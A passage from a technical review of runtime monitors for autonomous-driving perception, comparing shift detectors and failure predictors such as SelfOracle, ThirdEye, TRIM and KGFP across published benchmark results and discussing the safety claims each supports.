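RiskMonitor is less exposed to this problem, since its labels come from the true positions of other road users. It's still a failure predictor, though, and its results on nuScenes may not hold in conditions missing from its training data. It also depends on one planner. If engineers change how much room the planner leaves when passing a lorry, the set of dangerous errors changes, and they have to retrain or at least retest the monitor.

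Relevance is probably a better guide to how hard the car should react than to whether it should react. Suppose the Uber car had begun slowing gently, at 2 metres per second squared, when its classification of the object changed for the second time. Even without braking any harder, it would have reached the woman's path 1.3 seconds later and at 32 km/h instead of 63. If the object had been a plastic bag, the false alarm would have delayed the passengers by a few seconds.

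## Whether unfamiliar inputs are the ones perception gets wrong

Much of the disagreement over monitors is about whether networks make most of their mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers have tested this with small photographs, simulated cars and recordings of real drives. They run a network on labelled data, mark its errors and check which inputs were unfamiliar.

### Small photographs

Guérin and colleagues used three public image collections: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain photographs of animals, vehicles and other objects in 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN, which contains house numbers photographed from the street. For each collection, the team assembled nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets came from other collections and showed only classes that the network had no label for. Three were ordinary test images that the team had brightened, blurred or pixelated. The last three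 were images altered by adversarial attacks, which are small changes computed to make a network fail. Pairing each set with two network designs gave 54 combinations.

The team knew which images they had added, so they could then simulate a perfect shift detector. On novel classes, all its alarms were correct, but its median recall of errors was below 0.93, so in a typical combination more than 7% of the network's errors were on familiar images. Recall was even lower for the altered images and the attacks, and many of the alarms in those cases were for images the network had classified correctly.

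These recalls depend heavily on the mix of images in the test. One of the CIFAR-10 networks got 6.3% of ordinary test images wrong. If half of all images show novel classes, the formula gives a perfect shift detector a recall of 94%. If only 1% do, the recall falls to 14%, because most of the errors are then on ordinary images. If the shifted images are instead photographs at the middle level of brightening, 45% of which the network got wrong, the two recalls are 88% and 7%.

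Cars usually encounter fewer unfamiliar frames than familiar ones, so a half-and-half test favours the shift detector. But a network fit for the road should fail on far fewer than 6.3% of familiar frames. If it fails on 0.1% of them and 1% of all frames show something it has no label for, the perfect detector's recall rises back to 91%. The experiment shows that a perfect shift detector can miss errors, but it can't be used to estimate how many a car's monitor would miss.

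Guérin and colleagues also scored six real monitors on both tasks, finding unfamiliar images and finding errors. They tested statistically whether each monitor reliably beat each of the others across the 54 combinations. The rankings differed between the tasks. Outside-the-Box, which draws the smallest boxes that contain the training activations and flags anything outside them, clearly had the highest recall of errors but didn't stand out at finding unfamiliar images. The benefits of ReAct, which clips a network's largest activations before computing a score, were also clearest for finding errors.

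The difference in rankings is probably the more useful result for engineers, because nobody has a perfect shift detector. An engineer who picks a monitor by its published novelty-detection scores may miss one that catches errors better.

These experiments differ greatly from driving, though. The photographs are 32 pixels wide, and the networks only name the main object in each. The shifts are either software filters or images from a different collection. Some are more extreme than almost anything a car will meet, such as showing a photograph of a frog to a network that reads house numbers.

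### Simulated cars that left the road

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) tests SelfOracle, a shift detector for cars that steer by camera. The tests run in a simulator, where a car can be left to fail to see whether the monitor gave any warning. A single network turns each image into a steering angle, so there is no list of objects to check for errors. Instead, a failure means that the car hits something or leaves the road.

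SelfOracle's novelty score is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder (a network that compresses and restores images) trained on frames from sunny laps. To choose a threshold, the team fitted a gamma distribution, which has a long right tail, to the errors on those frames. In their example, the fitted curve has a mean of about 0.038, and a threshold of 0.065 would cause false alarms on 1% of sunny frames. While the car drives, the monitor averages the error over the last few frames so that one odd image doesn't stop it.

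The test used three driving networks on three tracks, in sunshine and in seven combinations of darkness, rain, snow and fog. An alarm counted as a warning only if it came in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the failure. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms in sunshine, the best autoencoder gave warning of 405 out of 526 failures, or 77%. It flagged 4.6% of the sunny windows. (The paper's introduction pairs the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but its results don't support that. At the stricter threshold, recall was 56%.)

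In bad weather and darkness, the same autoencoder raised 1,027 false alarms, and only 28% of its alarms came before a failure. Stocco and Calzana report this as a false-alarm rate of 12%, but they don't count false alarms in the windows directly after another false alarm, because the car would already have reacted.

Their totals suggest how many windows this removes. Another autoencoder in the test raised no alarms at the stricter threshold, and its results include 16,242 safe windows. Only 7,622 safe windows passed without an alarm from the best autoencoder. If the other 8,620 were all false alarms or repeats, as seems likely, the best autoencoder's score was above the threshold in 53% of the safe windows.

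Much of the time, then, SelfOracle was detecting bad weather. Its accuracy also fell only slightly when Stocco and Calzana required earlier warnings, even six seconds before the failure, although they had expected a large drop. They suspect this was because the tracks contained unusual conditions almost throughout. A car that has been driving through heavy rain for a minute will have a high novelty score at any moment before it crashes.

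The team had also trained the driving networks until they could complete several sunny laps without a failure, so almost every failure in the test happened in unfamiliar conditions. The test could therefore show little about how a shift detector handles errors on familiar inputs, which would require making the cars fail in sunny conditions.

### What the autoencoder missed

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, did this by damaging the driving network on purpose. In sunny weather, they tested 20 versions with faults of the kind developers introduce by accident, such as wrong labels in the training data or a badly chosen learning rate. These versions produced about two thirds of the 349 failures in the test. The other third came from an undamaged network in bad weather or poor light.

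The table shows the share of failures that SelfOracle's autoencoder detected in one-second windows at three distances from the failure. Each detection is based on the autoencoder's average score over the window.

| Time before the failure | Undamaged network, severe weather and darkness | Damaged networks, sunshine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 79% | 59% |
| 2 seconds | 68% | 9% |
| 3 seconds | 68% | 3% |

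The autoencoder detected most failures of the damaged networks only at the last moment, if at all. Stocco and colleagues describe a network that missed a right-hand bend and drove straight on. The images looked normal as the car approached the bend. The reconstruction error passed the threshold only after the mistake had taken the car off the road, into scenery that no training lap had included.

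Using the highest score in each window instead of the average raised the last column to 97%, 70% and 54%. But early warnings are the valuable ones, and the autoencoder still missed nearly half of the failures three seconds ahead, which the team considers enough time to avoid a failure at the simulator's speed of 30 miles per hour (48 km/h).

ThirdEye, the monitor they proposed, measures how the network responds to the image. For every pixel, it computes how much a small change would alter the steering angle, producing a map of which parts of the scene influence the steering. On a normal sunny lap, the map is brightest along the edges of the lane. Before a failure, it often spreads into the background. One of the best versions raises an alarm when the map changes unusually fast from frame to frame, and it detected at least 99% of the damaged networks' failures at all three distances.

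ThirdEye learns only from normal driving, without examples of failure, so it too measures how unusual something is. The comparison therefore doesn't show that failure prediction works better than shift detection. It suggests that an ordinary image can produce an unusual response inside the network, and that a monitor has to examine that response to detect it.

The near-perfect result is also open to doubt because Stocco and colleagues set the threshold using sunny laps driven by the undamaged network. ThirdEye may therefore have detected that a different network was driving, without being able to tell when that network was driving badly. In a real car, engineers would fit the monitor to the installed network, including any faults, and those faults might then look normal. The damaged networks also drove very badly, averaging more than 11 failures per lap. In the weather tests, where the network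 was undamaged, only about a third of this version's alarms were correct.

The same research group has since moved further from judging the image. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) trained several copies of the driving network from different random starting points and treated disagreement over the steering angle as a warning. They also tried a less demanding method that runs one network several times with random parts switched off. Across more than 250 failures in the same simulator, these methods found 6% to 15% more than SelfOracle and ThirdEye did. The ensemble caught most failures without any false alarms, although the car has to run all the copies at once.

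*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) applies failure forecasting to testing before release. The method computes where a simulated car could be in the next moments, looks for near misses, and varies the scene around each one to see whether it becomes a crash. It exposed 38% more failures than an existing failure predictor, but it doesn't monitor a driving system on the road.

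### Errors in lane maps

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, a preprint from September 2026, tested the density-based lane monitor described earlier on recordings of real drives, without artificial weather or deliberately damaged networks. The monitored network, LaneSegNet, draws the lanes around the car using images from seven cameras. A frame counts as a failure if the drawn lanes are on average more than half a metre from the true ones.

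The researchers compared the novelty score with monitors trained on frames where the network did well and frames where it did badly. Some of these monitors took the network's activations as input. Others used only its output, which was the predicted lanes and their confidence scores.

| What the monitor used | AUROC for lane errors |
|---|---|
| Novelty of the camera activations | 0.636 |
| Novelty of the activations arranged as an overhead view | 0.729 |
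| Activations, with training on errors | 0.780 |
| Drawn lanes and confidence, with training on errors | 0.825 |
| Lanes, confidence and activations, with training on errors | 0.811 |

The better novelty score did pick out frames with larger errors. At its chosen threshold, it flagged 16% of the frames, and the lanes in those were off by 0.66 metres on average, compared with 0.47 metres in the rest. However, the researchers had picked this version because its score was more closely related to lane error than the alternatives were, and they also used error labels to set the threshold. An engineer without such labels could not have known that the overhead view was a better choice than the cameras, and might have ended up with 0.636.

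Training on errors helped, and the most useful source of information was the lanes the network drew. The monitor received simple descriptions of them, such as their length, curvature and smoothness, whether their width stayed constant and whether two lanes nearly overlapped. Real lanes rarely wobble or change width every few metres, so a monitor can flag a possible error when the network draws one that does, without knowing anything about the scene.

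Adding the activations to this information did not clearly improve the monitor. AUROC changed by −0.014 (95% confidence interval −0.035 to +0.008). Combining the two monitors' scores instead of their inputs changed it by +0.007, and that interval also included zero. A small benefit remains possible, but a monitor may work nearly as well when the developer keeps the network's activations secret.

The lane measure doesn't count missed lanes, one of the most serious errors, because it compares only lanes that the network found and that could be matched to a true lane. Missed lanes are also likely to be harder to detect with monitors that examine the output, since a missing lane has no shape to check.

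### Errors in planned paths

The researchers repeated the test with VAD, an end-to-end planner, on nuScenes. A frame counted as a failure if the planned path was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's path over the next three seconds, or if it hit another road user whom the human driver had avoided. VAD failed on 31% of the 5,119 frames.

Here novelty scores barely predicted errors. The score for the front camera's activations had an AUROC of 0.500, which is chance, and the score for the overhead view reached 0.526. A monitor trained on errors reached 0.844 using the planner's activations. Another reached 0.900 using only the car's own motion, the planned path and the driving command, such as "turn left". With the planner's activations added, it reached 0.890.

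Suppose the car treats the riskiest fifth of frames with caution. With the monitor that uses motion, path and command, the failure rate among the remaining frames falls from 31% to 17%. This implies that about 89% of the frames in the riskiest fifth were failures, compared with 77% for the monitor that uses the planner's activations.

The gap between 0.526 and 0.844 overstates the case against novelty. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* scores the novelty of camera and overhead-view activations but trains the error monitor on planning-stage activations, which may carry more information about planning errors. A fair comparison would also score the novelty of the planning activations, or train an error monitor on the overhead-view ones. The lane test did compare both methods on the same overhead-view activations, and the gap was only 0.729 to 0.773.

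The monitor that uses motion, path and command also has an advantage, because the planned path is part of the definition of failure. The researchers therefore tried two other definitions that depend on information this monitor doesn't have. For paths that crossed the edge of the road, it still did better than the monitor that uses activations, scoring 0.818 against 0.780. For paths that passed within a metre of another road user, both scored about 0.70, which is a weak result for the kind of failure that matters most.

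### Turning corners

A monitor can also score highly by detecting a type of situation rather than the errors within it. The researchers found this when they defined failure as a planned heading more than 10 degrees from the human driver's. Heading errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so the driving command alone gave an AUROC of 0.795. Monitors with more information scored above 0.9, but every monitor was close to chance among sharply curved paths, where most of these errors occur.

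For example, suppose a planner drives 1,000 frames on straight roads and fails on 50, then drives 200 frames in turns and fails on 100. A monitor that gives all turns the same high score and all straight roads the same low score has an AUROC of 0.79, even though it can't distinguish the turns where the planner fails from the turns where it succeeds. If the car slowed down at every alarm, it would slow down for every turn, which a sensible planner already does.

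This criticism applies to both trained failure predictors and shift detectors. SelfOracle's alarms in bad weather show the same problem, with rain instead of corners. Computing the scores separately for each situation would be a useful check, but few of the papers on monitors do this.

The tests on lane maps and planned paths also cover only two networks, and the planning tests are open-loop, meaning the planner never controls the car. A path that differs from the human driver's may be safe, and many of the differences concern speed or timing more than direction. Xiong and colleagues similarly criticize tests of other failure detectors on fixed recordings, which don't show whether anyone could have acted on the alarm.

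A stronger reply in defense of shift detection is that the training and test frames came from the same datasets, with no deliberate change of conditions between them. The novelty scores therefore measured small differences within fairly familiar driving. There was little shift to detect, so it is hardly surprising that the scores did badly.

### Rain, snow and unfamiliar cities

Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, used recordings with real changes in conditions. Their network forecasts where cars and pedestrians will be over the next five seconds. The training drives took place in Moscow in dry weather, and the test drives added rain, snow and other cities such as Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor.

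Two monitors take the same activations as input, so comparing them avoids the mismatch in the planning test. One scores novelty by density, as the lane monitor does. The other is a small network trained to estimate the size of the forecasting error.

The density monitor was better than the error estimator at telling the new conditions from the old, with an AUROC of 0.568 against 0.523, but neither did it well. Wiederer and colleagues report that the density monitor still beat every earlier method they compared it with, which suggests that this shift was very hard to detect. This may be because the network receives positions, speeds and a road map instead of camera images, so snow affects its input only by changing how people move.

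The researchers compared how well the monitors ranked errors by discarding the highest-scoring scenes first and tracking the average error of the rest. This average falls faster when the ranking is better. They summarised the result as the area under the curve, where lower is better.

| Scenes discarded by | All scenes | Familiar scenes | Shifted scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty (density) | 0.440 | 0.436 | 0.462 |
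| Estimated error | 0.232 | 0.222 | 0.272 |

Over the full set of scenes, discarding at random gives 0.536, and a perfect ranking, which discards scenes in order of their true error, gives 0.190. Ranking by novelty achieves 28% of the reduction from random to perfect, and ranking by the error estimator achieves 88%. The error estimator was also much better than novelty on the shifted scenes, although it was trained only on the dry Moscow drives.

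Better detection of the shift wouldn't have helped much, because the shift added little error. Forecasts were off by an average of 1.03 metres in familiar conditions and 1.23 metres in the new ones. Most of the large errors came from situations that were difficult anywhere, such as a car suddenly changing lanes, and these situations can be entirely familiar.

Wiederer and colleagues nonetheless recommend using both monitors. When a scene looks novel but the estimated error is low, they think caution is warranted because the estimate may be unreliable there. This repeats the argument from test evidence, which their results don't refute. They don't specify how a planner should use the two scores.

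### When novelty is a good guide to error

How well novelty predicts error in these results depends largely on how much the shift harms the network's performance. The CIFAR-10 network's error rate was 16 times as high on novel classes, for which it has no labels, as on ordinary test images. On the brightened photographs, it was 7 times as high. The forecasting network's average error was only 1.2 times as large in new weather and new cities. One of the lane detectors that Wu and colleagues tested did slightly better in fog than in clear weather, so the presence of fog would not have helped predict its errors.

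A detector also misses failures that don't change what it measures. The autoencoder could recognise snow, but a bad steering decision on a sunny road didn't change the image until the car had moved. A monitor that measures only how unusual the scene is will probably miss mistakes caused by faulty training, sharp turns or unpredictable drivers. These causes remain as the training set grows, though better training may make the resulting errors rarer.

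For a shift detector to catch most errors, errors on familiar inputs must also be rare, and that depends on how strictly engineers define an error. If only a missed pedestrian in the car's path counts, errors on familiar inputs may become so rare that most remaining errors occur in unfamiliar conditions. None of the tests in this section used such a definition or an object detector, although TRIM and *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* do compare their predictors with novelty-based methods on object detection.

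Engineers can test whether a particular car's perception system makes more errors on unfamiliar inputs, though the result may not apply to other cars. They can sort labelled frames by novelty score, divide them into ten equal groups and compare the error rates. If the rate rises steeply towards the most unusual group, both overall and within rain, darkness and turns separately, the novelty score works as an error detector. If the rate stays flat, a novelty alarm is no reason to think that the current output is wrong.

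## Whether failure predictors are accurate enough, and stay so in new conditions

A failure predictor is usually a neural network too, so it can be wrong for the same reasons as the network it monitors. It may raise too many false alarms to be usable in a car, even on drives similar to those it was trained on. In new conditions, it may stop recognising perception errors when they become more frequent.

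### Missed objects on the road ahead

TRIM, the lidar monitor by Yatbaz and colleagues, is a good test of accuracy in familiar conditions because they report its false-alarm rates at many levels of recall. They also split the data by whole 20-second scenes, so the test frames are not near-copies of the training frames. TRIM monitors CenterPoint, a widely used lidar detector, on nuScenes.

A frame counts as a failure if CenterPoint misses any road user in a corridor that reaches 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to each side. Misses outside the corridor don't count. A road user is missed if no detection of the same class has its centre within 3 metres of the true centre, so a badly misplaced box is also a miss.

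The best version of TRIM uses 384 activation maps from two early stages of the detector. It reduces each map to five statistics (the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles), which gives 1,920 numbers per frame. A small network takes the numbers for the current frame and the three before it, which span 1.5 seconds, and estimates the probability of a miss. Yatbaz and colleagues included the earlier frames because failures often develop gradually, for example as a parked car hides more and more of a pedestrian.

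TRIM's AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.617 for a novelty score based on the distance to the 50 most similar training frames that CenterPoint had handled correctly. Treating low detector confidence as a warning gave 0.436, which is worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues suspect this is because frames with errors tend to contain more objects, which raises the highest confidence score in the frame.

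The false-alarm rates show what an AUROC of 0.704 would mean for a car. The last two columns below are calculated from the test set's 918 frames with errors and 5,101 without, at two frames per second.

| Failures caught | False-alarm rate | False alarms per minute | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 24 | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 51 | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 65 | 20% |
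| 95% | 75.9% | 77 | 18% |

Even when set to catch only 80% of failures, the monitor raises an alarm on 55% of all frames, far too many for a car to slow down each time. When set to catch 99% of failures, every version of the monitor flags more than 90% of the correct frames.

Even a perfect monitor would raise 18 alarms per minute on this test, because CenterPoint misses something in the corridor in 15% of frames. Many of those misses are probably harmless, such as a parked car 45 metres away. An engineer who wants the car to brake at every alarm therefore needs a narrower definition of failure as well as a more accurate monitor. Yatbaz and colleagues propose TRIM only as a signal that takes little compute and can be combined with other evidence.

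The threshold is also hard to set in advance. Yatbaz and colleagues trained the monitor three times, changing only the random seed. At a threshold of 0.5, recall averaged 66%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Anyone who retrains such a monitor has to set its threshold again.

The statistics also give some advance warning. A version using three stages of the detector had an AUROC of 0.692 for the current frame and 0.687 for the frame 1.5 seconds later. A car at 50 km/h covers about 21 metres in that time. But if the detector is missing an object now, it may still be missing it 1.5 seconds later, so part of the later score may come from errors that have already begun.

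### Why lidar results range from 0.70 to 0.93

Lidar monitors can exceed an AUROC of 0.704. In the 2024 study that found earlier layers more informative, Yatbaz monitored the same detector on the same dataset and reached 0.933. That study counted a missed object anywhere around the car as a failure, and its best monitor used whole activation maps instead of statistics.

Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024), in *Integrity Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, tried an intermediate definition of failure, counting only misses inside an ellipse that extends 30 metres ahead of the car, 20 metres behind it and 10 metres to each side. One of their monitors still used the whole lidar sweep. Another removed everything outside the ellipse and ran the rest through a copy of the detector's first stages.

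| Where a missed object counts | What the monitor used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere around the car | Statistics of the last layer | 0.732 |
| Anywhere around the car | Whole maps, last layer | 0.892 |
| Anywhere around the car | Whole maps, middle layer | 0.933 |
| Inside the ellipse | Whole maps, last layer | 0.770 |
| Inside the ellipse | Statistics, cropped sweep | 0.732 |
| Inside the ellipse | Whole maps, cropped sweep | 0.809 |
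| In the corridor ahead | Statistics over four frames | 0.704 |

Replacing whole maps with statistics lowers the AUROC considerably. A missed pedestrian covers only a tiny part of a map, so the map's average hardly changes, and the statistics don't record where anything is. TRIM's score is therefore modest partly because it uses so little data.

The definition of failure matters about as much. With whole maps from the last layer, counting only nearby misses lowered the AUROC from 0.892 to 0.770, possibly because recognising busy scenes then helps a monitor less. On KITTI, however, the same change raised the AUROC from 0.804 to 0.835. KITTI's annotations cover only objects in front of the car, so the change excluded fewer of them.

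Cropping the sweep didn't help consistently either. It lowered the AUROC to 0.738 on KITTI but raised it on nuScenes. At the threshold used on nuScenes, the cropped monitor caught 86% of failures but raised false alarms on 47% of correct frames.

Some results are also based on very few failures. In the camera study by Yatbaz and colleagues, the monitor that missed 11% of error frames on BDD missed 49% on KITTI with the same type of detector. Every miss rate they report for that detector on KITTI is a multiple of 1/98, which suggests the test set contained only 98 error frames. With so few frames, the monitor's true miss rate on KITTI could easily be 39% or 59%.

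### Taking a monitor to new conditions

All these figures come from test frames that resemble the training frames. Keser and Knoll likewise trained and tested Layer Feature Attention on separate parts of the same datasets. A car company would also want to know whether the predictors stay accurate when the car reaches another city or the weather changes.

Rahman's single-frame monitor lost accuracy when the test frames came from another dataset. Yatbaz and colleagues made adaptability to a new dataset one of the criteria for their camera monitors, and merged the object classes of KITTI and BDD into vehicles and people to make the two datasets compatible. For lidar, Yatbaz left domain changes to future work, and TRIM's developers plan to test other datasets and detectors. The lidar results above therefore do not show how well these monitors would work in a new city.

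Failure predictors don't always lose much accuracy in new conditions. Wiederer and colleagues' estimator of forecasting errors still worked well in new weather and new cities, but this was a mild test because the shift hardly affected the forecasts.

### An angle between two descriptions of an image

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (KGFP) is an attempt to make a failure predictor work in unfamiliar conditions by giving it a second opinion. Zimmermann and colleagues monitored YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, for missed people. They ran each photograph through YOLOv8 and through DINO, a general vision model that had learned from images without labels. Their monitor combines the two networks' features and then uses two encoders, small networks that produce a list of 64 numbers each. One list, $e_d$, describes the detector's view of the photograph and the other, $e_w$, describes DINO's.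 The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s = \frac{e_d \cdot e_w}{\lVert e_d \rVert \, \lVert e_w \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. In two dimensions, for example, the lists (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) are 37 degrees apart and have a score of 0.8. Training makes the angle small for photographs in which YOLOv8 found everyone and large for those in which it missed someone. The trained monitor raises an alarm when the score falls below 0.843, which means the angle is more than about 32 degrees.

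Two random lists of 64 numbers are nearly always close to right angles, so their score rarely differs from 0 by more than about 0.25. Zimmermann and colleagues chose the design partly so that a meaningless input would trigger an alarm by default. But an unfamiliar photograph may not produce random numbers, because its features may resemble familiar ones, as the airplane's do in Li and colleagues' example. Tests are therefore needed to show whether the angle widens when it should.

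Zimmermann and colleagues used everyday photographs from the public COCO collection as familiar images and six other sets as unfamiliar ones. Those six show similar subjects as cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects or tattoos, or in bad weather. On the familiar photographs, KGFP separated images with missed people from those without, with an AUROC of 0.929, while three shift detectors scored between 0.525 and 0.543, barely better than chance. On the unfamiliar sets, KGFP averaged 0.803 and the best of the three shift detectors averaged 0.689.

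### What the accepted images still contained

The advantage is much smaller on the measure closest to actual use. Zimmermann and colleagues chose a threshold that rejected 5% of the familiar images in which YOLOv8 had found everyone. They applied the same threshold to the unfamiliar sets, then measured the share of people that YOLOv8 had found in the images each monitor accepted. The shift detector in this table measures an image's distance from similar training images.

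| Images | No monitor | KGFP | Shift detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% | 65.1% |
| Bad weather | 66.1% | 71.4% | 68.3% |
| Handmade objects | 31.5% | 37.0% | 38.5% |
| Paintings | 29.7% | 36.2% | 32.8% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 29.5% | 32.7% |
| Cartoons | 13.2% | 19.3% | 14.3% |
| Tattoos | 9.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| Average of the six unfamiliar sets | 29.1% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

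On average, then, YOLOv8 had missed about two in three people in the unfamiliar images that KGFP accepted. The shift detector did better on sketches and handmade objects, and another shift detector reached 34.1% on sketches. Zimmermann and colleagues think the shift detectors did well there because such extreme style changes do coincide with object detector failures. But they claim in their conclusion 85% recall of people on both familiar and new domains, although the highest figure for any new domain is 71.4%.

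KGFP probably had a recall of only 34.2% despite an AUROC of 0.803 because it still ranked images fairly well but used a threshold from familiar photographs that was too lenient. When Zimmermann and colleagues averaged recall over all possible false-alarm rates, KGFP scored 55.8% on the unfamiliar sets and the nearest shift detector scored 47.5%. A stricter threshold would therefore have helped, but an engineer would need labelled images from the new conditions to set it. The false-alarm rates may also have changed by different amounts for different monitors, so the comparison between 34.2% and 32.8% may not be fair.

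The bad-weather row is the most relevant to driving. YOLOv8 found people about as well in bad weather as in familiar photographs, but the improvement from using KGFP fell from 20 percentage points to 5. This drop is a warning that the monitor may be less accurate in bad weather, but it doesn't measure by how much, because the two sets of images could also differ in other ways, such as how many crowds they contain.

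As Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison with shift detectors is also uneven because KGFP learned from images labelled for missed people, while the shift detectors learned only from images without misses. It is fairer to compare KGFP with other monitors that used the failure labels. One replaced the angle with an ordinary neural network that took features from both YOLOv8 and DINO. It scored 83.7% on familiar photographs and 34.2% on the unfamiliar sets, the same as KGFP. The angle score therefore seems to contribute little to performance in new conditions.

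Another monitor used the failure labels but only DINO's features. It scored 69.1% on familiar data and 30.0% on the unfamiliar sets, below the shift detector's 32.8%. Training on failures doesn't guarantee better results under shift if the monitor lacks information about how the monitored detector is behaving.

### Why the monitor and the detector share blind spots

A failure predictor that relies on a detector's activations can use only the information those activations contain. Suppose no training image shows a person carrying a large sheet of plywood that hides everything above the knees. The detector may never have learned to connect legs under a board with a person, so its activations may look like those for a fence. During the predictor's training, activations like these came from real fences, where the detector correctly reported no person. The predictor has therefore learned to classify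 them as safe, and it will raise no alarm when the detector misses the person.

More data from the same source won't necessarily fix this. If the test drives don't include anyone carrying plywood, the monitor's measured recall will also be too high. Missing annotations add to the problem.

When a monitor shares perception's blind spots, unflagged misses increase faster than perception's total misses in new conditions. Suppose perception misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames in its home country, and the monitor catches 80% of these misses. Unflagged misses then occur in 0.2% of frames. In a new country, perception misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames and the monitor catches only 30% of the misses, so unflagged misses occur in 7% of frames. Perception's misses have increased 10-fold, but the misses that reach the planner without a warning have increased 35-fold.

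### Features from another network

One remedy is to give the monitor information that doesn't come from the detector. DINO was trained on different images and for a different purpose, so it may respond to the person's legs even if the detector doesn't. Zimmermann and colleagues credit features from outside models like DINO with improving failure prediction, but none of their published comparisons removes the outside model altogether, so it's unclear how much it adds. The choice of model made a modest difference. With CLIP instead of DINO, the average on the unfamiliar sets was 32.6%, and with SigLIP, another model trained on images and text, it was 35.2%.

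Zimmermann and colleagues accept that the monitor could perform worse on images very different from anything in the outside model's training data. The outside model also takes time to process an image. They didn't measure how much time, but suggest running the check only every few frames, which would delay some alarms.

*Interpretable Model Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* describes an earlier method, from 2023, in which a separate classifier checks whether each detected person is plausible, using features that don't depend on colour. This can flag a hallucinated pedestrian before the car brakes for it, but not a missed pedestrian, because there is no detection to check.

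### Failures made on purpose

Engineers could also produce more failures for the monitor to learn from. They might add fog to recorded images, delete some of the lidar points that fall on a pedestrian, or insert a person with a sheet of plywood into a street scene. They would then run the detector and record its mistakes. They wouldn't have to label the inserted people by hand, because they would know where they put them, and they could simulate dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk.

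Making artificial failures resemble real ones is difficult. Keser and colleagues' shift detector did much better on synthetic raindrops than on real rainy scenes. A failure predictor could similarly learn to recognise simulated fog rather than the effect of fog on detection. Artificial failures are therefore most promising for hazards that engineers already know about and can simulate well.

### Failure types found in recordings

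*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) describes a method for finding such hazards in recordings of failures. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, first explains the likely cause of each failure. A language model then groups the explanations into named types, repeating the grouping several times with differently worded instructions and merging the results. From 1,500 dashcam videos of collisions and near misses, the method produced types such as rear-end collisions, unsafe lane changes and failures caused by poor visibility.

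Gupta and colleagues turn these types into a monitor by giving a general model the latest images and the list of types, then asking it whether a safety problem is developing. They compared this monitor with classifiers trained on labelled failures and with the same general model without the list. They tested all of them on dashcam videos and on a simulated indoor robot that steers by camera. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

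| Monitor | Crash videos, familiar source | Crash videos, other source | Robot, familiar building | Robot, other building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 65.3 | 25.2 | 78.8 | 22.4 |
| General model without failure types | 54.1 | 69.6 | 67.4 | 40.5 |
| General model with failure types | 71.4 | 77.9 | 77.2 | 50.0 |

The trained classifiers did well on videos like those they were trained on and far worse on others, as critics of failure prediction would expect. But F1 depends on the alarm threshold and on how many of the test videos contain a failure. Some of the drop may therefore come from a threshold that no longer suited the videos, as probably happened with KGFP, rather than from an inability to recognise danger. The mix of videos may also explain why the general model scored higher on crash videos from the other source than on familiar ones.

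Most of the advantage in new conditions came from the general model. Without any failure types, it scored 44 points higher than the trained classifier on the crash videos from the other source, and the failure types added another 8 points. In the robot's new building, the failure types added about 10 points. In one trial there, the robot was about to drive into a glass door that it had mistaken for an open passage. The monitor matched the scene to a known type of failure and switched the robot to a safer planner, which avoided the collision.

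This evidence about perception monitors is encouraging but indirect, because Gupta and colleagues predict crashes, not perception errors, and most crashes in the dashcam videos came from human driving. The average warning came 0.61 seconds before the event. A car at 50 km/h travels about 8 metres in that time, which is too short a distance to stop in. The explanations behind the types can also be wrong. On recordings of real robot arms doing kitchen tasks, only 57% of the explanations agreed with those of human experts, as graded by a language model.

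Gupta and colleagues also used the discovered types to decide where to collect more training data for the robot. Adding 40,000 examples from places with features such as thin objects and blank walls cut its failure rate from 46% to 18%, while adding the same number from randomly chosen places cut it only to 34%. Fixing a known weakness this way may be better than training a monitor to warn about it, but engineers then have to test the monitor again.

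## What safety claim each monitor supports

A good monitor raises few alarms on most drives, so a safety case that relies on it depends on what the developer can claim when there is no alarm. That claim differs among the four kinds of monitor, and each version depends on assumptions that the monitor can't check.

| Monitor | What the developer may claim while there is no alarm | What has to be true |
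|---|---|---|
| Shift detector | Perception's error rate is the one measured in testing. | The tests represent familiar driving, and the detector flags every shift that raises the error rate. |
| Failure predictor | Errors without a warning occur on a share $e(1-r)$ of all frames. | The error rate $e$ and the monitor's recall $r$ are the same on the road as in testing. |
| Performance monitor | Average quality over the latest stretch is above the agreed limit. | The monitor's signals still relate to true quality as they did in testing. |
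| Task-aware monitor | The perception error is within a stated bound that the vehicle can tolerate. | The vehicle really can tolerate it, and the monitor recognises larger errors on the road as well as it did in testing. |

Hodge and colleagues describe monitoring as a way to ensure that assumptions made at design time stay valid in operation. A shift detector does this for the assumption that the measured error rate still holds, but it does not lower that rate.

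A failure predictor lowers the number of errors that reach the planner without a warning. If perception fails on 2% of frames and the monitor catches 80% of the failures, 0.4% of all frames have an error and no warning. The error rate among frames without an alarm is slightly higher, because false alarms remove some correct frames from that group. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it is 0.45%.

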